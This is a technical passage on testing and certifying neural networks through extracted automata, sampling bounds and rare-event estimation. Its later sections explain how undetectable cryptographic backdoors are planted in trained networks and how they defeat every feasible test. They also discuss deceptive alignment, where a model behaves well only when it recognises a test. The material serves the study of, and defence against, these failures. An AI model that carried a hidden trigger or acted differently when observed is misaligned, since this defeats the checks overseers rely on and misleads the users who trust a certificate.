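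Results varied more on the network for two types of bracket, which made errors on 0.35% of its validation strings. Mayr and colleagues checked five times, at ε = 0.005, whether it accepted only balanced strings. One run found a violation after 90 seconds, and the average running time implies that the other four passed within milliseconds. Those four results are still correct if the network accepts unbalanced strings on fewer than 0.5% of draws.

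To test the method on known faults, Mayr and colleagues trained the online-shop network on some sequences that broke two rules, one forbidding buying with an empty cart and the other forbidding two purchase clicks in a row. The network classified all 16,000 test sequences as its training labels required, and on-the-fly checking found violations of both rules. The DFA for the empty-cart rule also suggested a cause, since the faulty sequences all involved viewing the product list during an open session. Learning the violations took between 103 and 428 seconds on average, compared with 8 to 36 seconds for extracting the whole network. One run on the repeated-click rule at ε = 0.01 probably missed the planted fault, since it ended after 0.002 seconds, about as fast as the runs that found nothing on the cruise controller.

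### Logs, DNA and a pair of networks

Mayr and colleagues also checked a network trained to predict the next message in the logs of a distributed file system. Their classifier labels a log as normal if the network gives it a probability above 2 × 10⁻⁷. On a balanced test set of 33,600 logs, it never labelled an abnormal log as normal. They then checked that no log labelled normal contains a message type absent from the normal training logs. Every run found violations, the first within six seconds on average. The DFA showed that some of them had such a message among their first two entries. A log's probability falls with every message while the threshold stays fixed, so very short logs pass it easily. This may explain some of the violations.

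Another rule was that logs labelled normal contain message types 4 and 21 at most five times in total. (This is the 2020 wording. The 2021 paper reverses the rule, so that every log with at most five such messages must be labelled normal, and almost any random log would be a counterexample.) The classifier passed tests of 600 and 8,295 random logs, but this may be very weak evidence that it follows the rule. Of the roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ possible logs of ten messages, at most five million can have a probability above 2 × 10⁻⁷. If the test drew uniformly from logs of ten messages, the length used in training, it almost certainly never drew one that the classifier labels as normal, so any rule about normal logs would have passed.

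The DNA network reads sequences of 50 letters and decides whether they contain a TATA box, a short region that marks where the copying of a gene begins. Every attempt to extract a DFA from this network timed out, but on-the-fly checking could still test whether the network accepts only sequences with more A's and T's than C's and G's in the six positions where the box belongs. The check took 14 minutes and found no violation in 105,967 random sequences, which certified ε = δ = 0.0001. About two thirds of random sequences break this condition, so the sample included many that the network could have wrongly accepted. However, a network that rejects every sequence would also pass. Mayr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the network is a probably correct approximation of the property, but that would also require it to accept the sequences that do contain a TATA box. A tester should at least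 count how many of the sampled sequences the network accepts.

Checking that a network accepts only strings in a given language can miss strings in that language that the network rejects. Mayr and colleagues trained one network on Tomita's fifth grammar, a standard regular language, and another on part of that language. Both networks passed a test that they accept only strings of the grammar, with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.0001. When L\* instead learned the set of strings on which the two networks disagree, it returned a non-empty DFA, and the second network was found to reject the empty string. A larger inclusion test would not have found this difference, because inclusion only restricts which strings a network accepts. L\* found it without relying on random sampling, because the empty string is always among its first queries.

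### Using the model to look for violations

On-the-fly checking depends on random strings and L\*'s own queries to find the first violation. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, use each candidate model to search for one. The rule must be given as a DFA, and the method repeats these steps:

1. L\* builds a candidate DFA from membership queries.
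2. A model checker looks for a forbidden string that the candidate accepts.
3. If it finds one, the tester runs the network on it. If the network accepts the string, the violation is real and the search ends. Otherwise, the string is a counterexample to the candidate, and L\* corrects it.
4. If the candidate obeys the rule, the tester draws random strings and looks for any that the network accepts and the candidate rejects. If there are none, the tester certifies the network. If there is one, L\* uses it to correct the candidate.

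When the candidate obeys the rule, every violation by the network is a string that the network accepts and the candidate rejects. The random test gives the usual guarantee, which bounds the probability of such strings. The learner can stop even if the candidate still accepts strings that the network rejects, because those strings don't affect the guarantee.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested the method on 30 LSTM networks, each trained on a random DFA with up to 30 states. They made 138 rules by turning some rejecting states of these DFAs into accepting ones, so a network that had learned its DFA perfectly would satisfy every rule made from it. They set ε = δ = 0.0005 and a time limit of ten minutes.

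| Method | Rules with a violation found | Mean time | Mean length of violations | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract a DFA, then check it | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

The property-directed method needed models with 26 states on average, compared with 319 for full extraction. But random testing found violations of at least 13 rules for which the property-directed method found none.

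The comparison of running times is unfair to random testing. Khmelnitsky and colleagues calculated its sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires 16.6 million strings at these settings. At its average speed of about 3,100 queries per second, random testing would need about an hour and a half to certify a network, far longer than the time limit. A test that certifies a network only if it finds no violations needs just 15,202 strings for the same guarantee, which would take about five seconds. However, if random testing had stopped after that many strings, it would have missed some of the rarer violations.

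The property-directed method has a clearer advantage in the violations it returns, which are short and often reveal a pattern. One violation was the string abcee, in which abce takes the candidate DFA around a loop. The network accepted every string made of 1 to 100 repetitions of abce and then a single e, all of which are forbidden. An automatic version of this check found such families of strings for 81 of the 109 violations.

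Khmelnitsky and colleagues also trained seven networks to recognise chains of contacts between people in places such as schools and hospitals. For each network, the property-directed method found a forbidden chain of only two people that the network wrongly accepted, taking 0.4 seconds on average. Random testing was about as fast but returned chains of up to 71 people. A two-person chain shows exactly which contact the network should have rejected. But the training chains had 5 to 15 people, so these errors may reflect how the networks treat unusually short inputs rather than what they learned about contacts.

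How the tester draws strings in step 4 also matters. *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022) compared three methods of drawing them on the same 138 rules, with a five-minute limit. Random strings led to violations of 94 rules, strings generated from the candidate DFA to violations of 109, and a search for strings near the network's decision boundary to violations of only 30. Generating strings from the candidate therefore works well for finding violations, but these strings are not independent draws from a fixed D, so a certificate still requires a final test on a fresh sample.

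### Stability under small changes

Robustness, which DeepPAC estimated for images, can also be checked for networks that read strings. Such a network is robust around a given string if it gives the same answer to every string within a certain distance of it. In 2022, Khmelnitsky and colleagues certified networks as robust for strings of 50 to 500 symbols with up to five changes.

The formal definition measures violations by their probability among all strings, so a network can satisfy it almost regardless of how it behaves near a single input. A string of 50 symbols over a two-letter alphabet has about 2.4 million neighbours within five substitutions, out of 2⁵⁰ strings of that length. Even a network that is wrong on all of these neighbours would violate the property on only about two in a billion random strings of that length. A certificate with ε = 0.01 is informative only if D is a distribution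 over the neighbours.

Hong and colleagues check the stability of the extracted register automaton instead. In 2025, they proved that for a fixed number of registers, an algorithm can find in polynomial time the nearest sequence that changes the automaton's answer. The algorithm builds a graph in which each path represents an altered sequence and the path's length is the size of the change, then finds the shortest path that leads to a different answer. One of their automata recognises rising share prices and accepts the sequence 0, −1, 5, 3, 7, 9, 6, 8. If only the last price can change, it must fall by 5 before the automaton rejects the sequence, so the answer is stable under any smaller change to that price.

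Their procedure adds this check to the equivalence test. For every sampled sequence on which the automaton and the network agree, it looks for a neighbour that changes the automaton's output, and runs the network on that neighbour if it finds one. If the network's output stays the same, the automaton is wrong and the learner corrects it. If the network's output also changes, the two sequences prove that the network is not robust at that point. The procedure accepts the automaton only if, for all the sampled sequences on which the two models agree, it finds no neighbour that changes the automaton's output.

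Let λ be the probability that a sequence from D is one on which the two models agree but the automaton is unstable. The automaton can pass only if none of the n sampled sequences is of this kind, so the argument for a test that allows no disagreements gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

λ ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n).

Hong and colleagues write η for this δ. For n = 600 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.5% for a single test, or 0.88% if δ has to cover ten rounds.

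Hong and colleagues applied the procedure to an LSTM and a transformer for each of their 18 languages. They used four distance measures, for a total of 144 cases, all with a radius of 1. They also compared three learners: an L\*-style learner, a constraint solver that fits an automaton to a sample, and a local search that improves an automaton by small random changes.

| Learner | Certified | Refuted | Undecided |
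|---|---|---|---|
| L\*-style | 19 | 73 | 52 |
| Constraint solver | 34 | 102 | 8 |
| Local search | 32 | 103 | 9 |

The text of the 2025 paper gives 104 refuted and 8 undecided cases for local search, but its results table lists one more timeout. A case is undecided when the learner did not produce an accurate enough automaton. Eight cases were undecided with every learner because the transformer had failed to learn two of the languages.

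A refutation doesn't always mean the network made a mistake. No learner certified any network under edit distance, which allows a number to be inserted, deleted or replaced. Inserting one number can stop an increasing sequence from increasing, and a correct network should then change its answer. When only the last number could change, the constraint solver certified both networks for all eleven languages of numerical patterns.

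### From a stable automaton to a stable network

Hong and colleagues treat a stable automaton as a certificate that the network is robust. When the procedure instead refutes robustness around a sequence w, the refutation applies to the network, because the procedure has run the network on both w and the neighbour that gets a different answer. A certificate does not apply to the network, because the stability check runs the network only on neighbours of w for which the automaton gives a different answer, and a stable automaton has none.

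Suppose the two models agree on w and the automaton is stable there, but the network changes its answer on a neighbour w′. The automaton gives w′ the same answer as w, so the two models disagree on w′. The equivalence test limits the total probability of such disagreements under D, but D may almost never produce w′. If D generates only whole numbers, for example, the network could change its answer whenever a sequence contains a fraction, and neither the equivalence test nor the stability check would detect this.

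In two cases, both using Manhattan distance (the sum of the changes to all the numbers), the procedure certified a network with one learner and refuted it with another. It certified an LSTM that had learned a counting language when it used the constraint solver's automaton, but refuted the same network in under a minute with each of the other two learners. It also certified the transformer for sequences with a single valley using the constraint solver, but refuted it after almost three hours using local search. Each refutation includes a pair of similar sequences that the network classifies differently, so neither network is robust everywhere. The certificates still satisfy the theorem, which limits only the automaton's instability.

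A weaker claim about random changes can be proved. Draw w from D, change it slightly at random to get w′, and call the distribution of the changed sequences D′. The network can give different answers to w and w′ only if the two models disagree on w, the automaton is unstable at w, or the two models disagree on w′. The probability of a different answer is therefore at most

D(B) + λ + D′(B).

In the experiments, the guarantees limit D(B) to 10% and λ to 0.5%, but bounding D′(B) requires another equivalence test, on changed sequences. Testing the network directly is simpler and doesn't require an automaton. If the network gives the same answer to both sequences in each of 300 random pairs, the tester can be 95% confident that random changes of this kind alter its answer at most 1% of the time. The automaton is more useful for finding changes that alter the answer, because the nearest sequence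 to which it gives a different answer is a good one to try on the network.

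## Disagreements that sampling misses

A test on n sampled inputs is unlikely to detect disagreements that occur much less often than once in n inputs. With δ = 0.05, agreement on about 300,000 sampled inputs certifies ε = 0.00001. If users then send a billion inputs from D, the guarantee still allows 10,000 disagreements on average.

Estimating a low failure rate takes even more queries than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 0.00001 with a standard error one-tenth as large takes about ten million queries.

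### Sampling where disagreements are likely

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from another distribution, Q, which favours the places where the tester expects disagreements. It then corrects for this choice by weighting each disagreement:

d(A) = average of 1[N(x) ≠ A(x)] · D(x)/Q(x), with x drawn from Q.

The first factor is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise.

When D is uniform over 20-symbol strings of letters and brackets, the four-state DFA for brackets nested up to depth two disagrees with a correct network on about 3 in 100,000 strings. A tester who suspects that the disagreements are among balanced strings with at least three pairs of brackets, which make up 0.014% of D, can draw half the sample from D and half from these strings alone. About one draw in ten is then a disagreement, and each counts as 0.00029 instead of 1 to correct for the oversampling. A sample of 1,000 gives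 the disagreement rate with a relative standard error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need more than three million inputs for the same precision.

Drawing half the sample from D protects the tester against a wrong guess, because no disagreement can then have a weight above 2. But if the disagreements lie where the tester didn't expect them, only that half can find them, so a sample of 1,000 without any disagreement certifies a disagreement rate of at most 0.6%, compared with 0.3% for ordinary sampling. Importance sampling is good at measuring disagreements of a kind the tester can already find, but it doesn't reduce the number of samples needed to certify that there are no others.

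Kim and colleagues start with uniform draws, keep the inputs on which the model fails, shift Q towards the values those inputs share, and repeat. They tested this method on school mathematics problems, with about 100,000 variants of each. On one problem, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, came from variants containing the fraction 2/7. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer queries than uniform sampling. However, they report results only for model-problem pairs with enough observed failures for a reliable estimate. Q doesn't change after a round with no failures, so the method can't improve on uniform sampling until it finds a failure.

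### Estimates that use the network's internals

A tester with access to the network's internals can look for a good Q directly. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random input makes a particular token the top choice of transformers with one, two and four layers. They found the true probabilities by running each network on 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight distributions, then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the network.

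Their importance samplers use gradients to find inputs that raise the target token's score. Their main alternative, a form of *activation extrapolation*, can estimate the token's probability without finding an input that produces it. It splits each vector of internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real vectors into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the fraction of these artificial vectors that would produce the token. This method treats the two parts as independent, although uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent.

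Wu and Hilton (2024) got better estimates from importance sampling, but only after a correction. Many raw estimates were zero, so they adjusted all of them with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods without this correction. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate, which is the safer error in a certificate. The paper's own method, which moves through the space of activations in stages, had less overall bias, but its errors varied more from token to token. None of these estimates comes with a failure probability δ, so they cannot replace the sampled test.

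Extrapolation can estimate the probability of an output even when no search finds an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen hash value, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that value's probability. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that works without running the network on any inputs, but it applies to untrained networks with random weights.

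### Approaching the tail in steps

If the network outputs numbers, the difference |N(x) − A(x)| shows how close an input comes to exceeding the margin λ. A tester can use such near misses without access to the network's internals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do this for the length of a language model's responses:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts and keep the 100 with the longest responses.
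2. Set the threshold at the shortest of these 100.
3. Make small random changes to the 100 prompts, rejecting any change that takes the response below the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the prompts reach the target length. Each completed stage contributes a factor of 0.1 to the estimate.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. At the last stage, 33.5% of prompts reached the target of 20,000 tokens, which gives an estimate of 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 0.03%. This took 3,700 calls. Ordinary sampling would be expected to find about one such response in the same number of calls.

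In four comparisons in other settings, the method's average estimates fell within the 95% confidence intervals from ordinary sampling. Eshra and colleagues did not check the method on much rarer events. The prompts were nearly random strings of tokens, and using a different model to generate them changed D, which changed some estimates by a factor of up to about 100. The method also depends on near misses. If the two models differ widely on one isolated input but agree closely on all nearby inputs, the earlier stages cannot guide the search toward that input.

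Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a sample of queries to a larger set. For each sampled query, they estimate the probability p that a random answer shows an unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict the highest score in the larger set.

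On Claude models from 2024, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses were very large. A tester could fit the same kind of line to the largest differences between a network and its extracted model. The forecast would assume that the rarest differences follow the pattern of the ten largest in the sample and that the distribution D stays the same. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in distribution.

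### Searching the network's internal states

For recurrent networks, there is a more direct way to find counterexamples. The search that Weiss and colleagues developed in 2018 compares the candidate DFA with a second simple model, which it builds from the network's state vectors. It divides the space of these vectors into regions and treats each region as one state of an automaton. At first there is only one region. The search then reads strings in order of length, following both automata at once, and looks for two kinds of conflict:

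- The network and the candidate give different answers on a string. That string is a counterexample.
- Two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the candidate. At least one of the two automata must then be wrong.

To resolve the second kind of conflict, the search finds an ending that makes the candidate classify the two strings differently, then runs the network on both strings with that ending attached. If the candidate's classification of either extended string differs from the network's, the search has found a counterexample. Otherwise the region is too coarse, so the search splits it and starts again.

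Suppose the candidate is the DFA for depth two. The prefixes (( and ((() both leave two brackets unclosed, so the network's state vectors after them are probably close together and in the same region. But the candidate is in different states after them, because the third opening bracket in ((() sends it to its trap state. Adding )) to each prefix separates these states. The network accepts both (()) and ((())), but the candidate rejects ((())), which is therefore a counterexample.

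Weiss and colleagues compared this search with random sampling on their two bracket networks, allowing each extraction 400 seconds. The sampler tried up to 1,000 random strings of each length, from short to long.

| Network | Method | Deepest nesting learned | Fidelity on training strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | State search | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | Random sampling | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | State search | 8 | 99.98% |
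| LSTM | Random sampling | 3 | 94.19% |

On the GRU, a type of recurrent network similar to an LSTM, random sampling found the counterexample `))` after 0.4 seconds and `(()i)ma` after another 32.6 seconds, then found no more. The second find was lucky, because only about one random seven-symbol string in 22,000 is balanced with a depth of exactly two. The state search found ten counterexamples in about 50 seconds, including `((()))` in 2.1 seconds and `(((())))` in 3.1 seconds. One of the last it found was the unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepts.

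The search also exposed errors in an LSTM trained to recognise simple e-mail addresses. The network had made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which contains an @ sign. In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexample other than one supplied at the start. By the rule of three, 2,000 correct answers only show that the error rate on that test distribution is below about 0.15%, so these errors are consistent with the test result.

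Finding counterexamples did not produce a good model of the e-mail network. After 178 seconds, L\* built a 134-state DFA whose answers on the training strings were nearly random, and the extraction ran out of time during the next correction. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA could represent what the network had learned.

The method also needs access to the network's state vectors, and it gives no ε or δ guarantee for the candidates it accepts. Finding no conflict shows only that the candidate agrees with the second automaton, which may itself be wrong. In one of 54 extractions from networks trained on random regular languages, the search accepted a two-state DFA that matched the network poorly.

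Random sampling can supply the missing bound. Once the state search finds nothing more or runs out of time, the tester freezes the DFA and tests it on a fresh sample from D. The tester can also use counterexamples from the search to help choose a Q for importance sampling. A tester without access to the network's internals can replace the state search with another method, such as the property-directed search, which uses a model checker to propose strings.

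### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some disagreements are too hard for any practical search to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the hypothetical example of a bank that pays a company to train a network for approving loans. The company can add a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the network's answer by slightly altering an application, for example by changing the last digits of the loan amount.

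The main construction uses a digital signature scheme. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The company adds a signature check to the finished network, treating one part of each input as a message and another as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the network gives whatever answer the company has chosen; otherwise it answers as before.

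Goldwasser and colleagues prove that without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original and altered networks differ, except with negligible probability. This remains true if the algorithm can read the altered network's weights, although reading them may reveal that a signature check is present. Neither importance sampling nor a search of internal states can therefore find a trigger. Like most of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. The proof also assumes that the tester is limited to a feasible amount of computation and that the inputs have room for a signature. The 360 sentences from the decision-tree experiments don't meet this last condition, because a tester can try them all.

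Suppose the bank extracts a decision tree that matches the original network exactly. The tree will pass every feasible test against the altered network, but the two disagree on every input whose signature changes the answer. The PAC guarantee still holds, because if these inputs had a noticeable probability under a D that the bank can sample, random draws would find one, which the theorem rules out. For example, with a 256-bit signature and one valid signature per message, a random input would trigger the backdoor with a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁷. But the bound only covers inputs drawn from D, and someone with the key can choose the input. A rule that always holds for the tree may therefore fail for the altered network whenever the company chooses.

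For some simple networks, reading the weights doesn't help either. If certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, a company can plant a backdoor in networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish them from honestly trained ones. The company only has to tamper with the random numbers used in training. The practical threat from this backdoor is less clear, because an attacker without the key can efficiently outperform the key's owner. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out this weakness and describes another backdoor for which the key gives a provably exponential advantage.

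### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether the network has one. One approach averages the network's answers over random changes to the input, but an attacker who knows the size of these changes can design a trigger that still works despite them. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) instead query the network far from the suspicious input.

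Suppose the correct output is close to a linear function of the input. To estimate the output at x\*, the user picks two random points on a line through x\*, queries the network at both, and extends the straight line through the two outputs to x\*. The method chooses the points so that each, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the input region, so an attacker who has corrupted only a small share of inputs can rarely affect them. Repeating this and taking the median removes the occasional bad result. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input variables, d, but the basic version can increase the network's ordinary error by a factor of about 20d.

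For yes-or-no inputs, a second method works if the correct labels are close to a function such as a shallow decision tree. It queries the network to find which combinations of inputs matter, then uses separate, correctly labelled examples to estimate how much each combination matters. The resulting model doesn't depend on how the attacker altered the network.

Both methods use only black-box queries, but they need the right kind of assumption about the correct labels, and they don't recover the network's own behaviour. An extracted model that misses the backdoor may even be an advantage for someone who wants to replace the network, but it's a failure for anyone who wants to know what the network will do.

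*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) considers a defender who tries to recognise a backdoor trigger when it arrives as an input. The attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. In this setting, an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that can be efficiently PAC-learned. The defender can learn a new model from random examples and flag any input on which the network's output differs from the new model's. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general polynomial-size circuits.

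An extracted model can serve as such a check because running it alongside the network takes little extra compute. Any disagreement can then be seen when it happens, including one caused by a trigger that no test could have found. On inputs from D, a certified model would raise an alarm at most a fraction ε of the time. With ε = 0.00001, that is up to 10,000 alarms in a billion inputs, which someone would still have to investigate.

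### When the network is not a fixed function

Every bound so far assumes that the network N computes the same function in use as in the test. If the provider updates N, the certificate applies only to the old version. The tester then has to test the extracted model against the new version, preferably on fresh inputs, since the provider may have trained the new version on the old queries.

Many language models sample their answers, so the same input can produce different outputs. A test that draws one answer per input still bounds the average probability that a new answer to a new input will disagree with the extracted model. But it doesn't bound the probability of at least one disagreement when users repeat a question. An input with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disagreement per answer has a 63% chance of producing at least one disagreement in 10,000 attempts.

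In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to the 2024 model Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With random sampling and 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. A tester who turns off random sampling therefore learns little about rare answers in normal use. One remedy is to turn it off in normal use as well. Another is to treat the majority of several answers as the output, as Kim and colleagues do, which makes the output more stable but multiplies the computation needed for every query.

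A network may also answer differently when it recognises a test. Wu and Hilton discuss *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that a model uses clues to tell whether it is in training or in use and behaves well only in training. Such a network can still be a fixed function if the clues count as part of its input, but the test inputs then contain different clues from the inputs users send. If the two groups of inputs don't overlap, the total variation distance between their distributions is 1, and the certificate guarantees nothing about use, however many samples of the same kind are added to the test.

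Testers can make a test harder for the model to recognise by building it from real inputs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes the openings of past conversations, removes identifying details and has the new model write the next response. Developers can then compare the predicted rate of misbehaviour with the rate after release. Conversations in which the model uses tools are the hardest to replay, because the tester may have to recreate files or other systems as they were at the time. Eshra and colleagues note that the method loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough.
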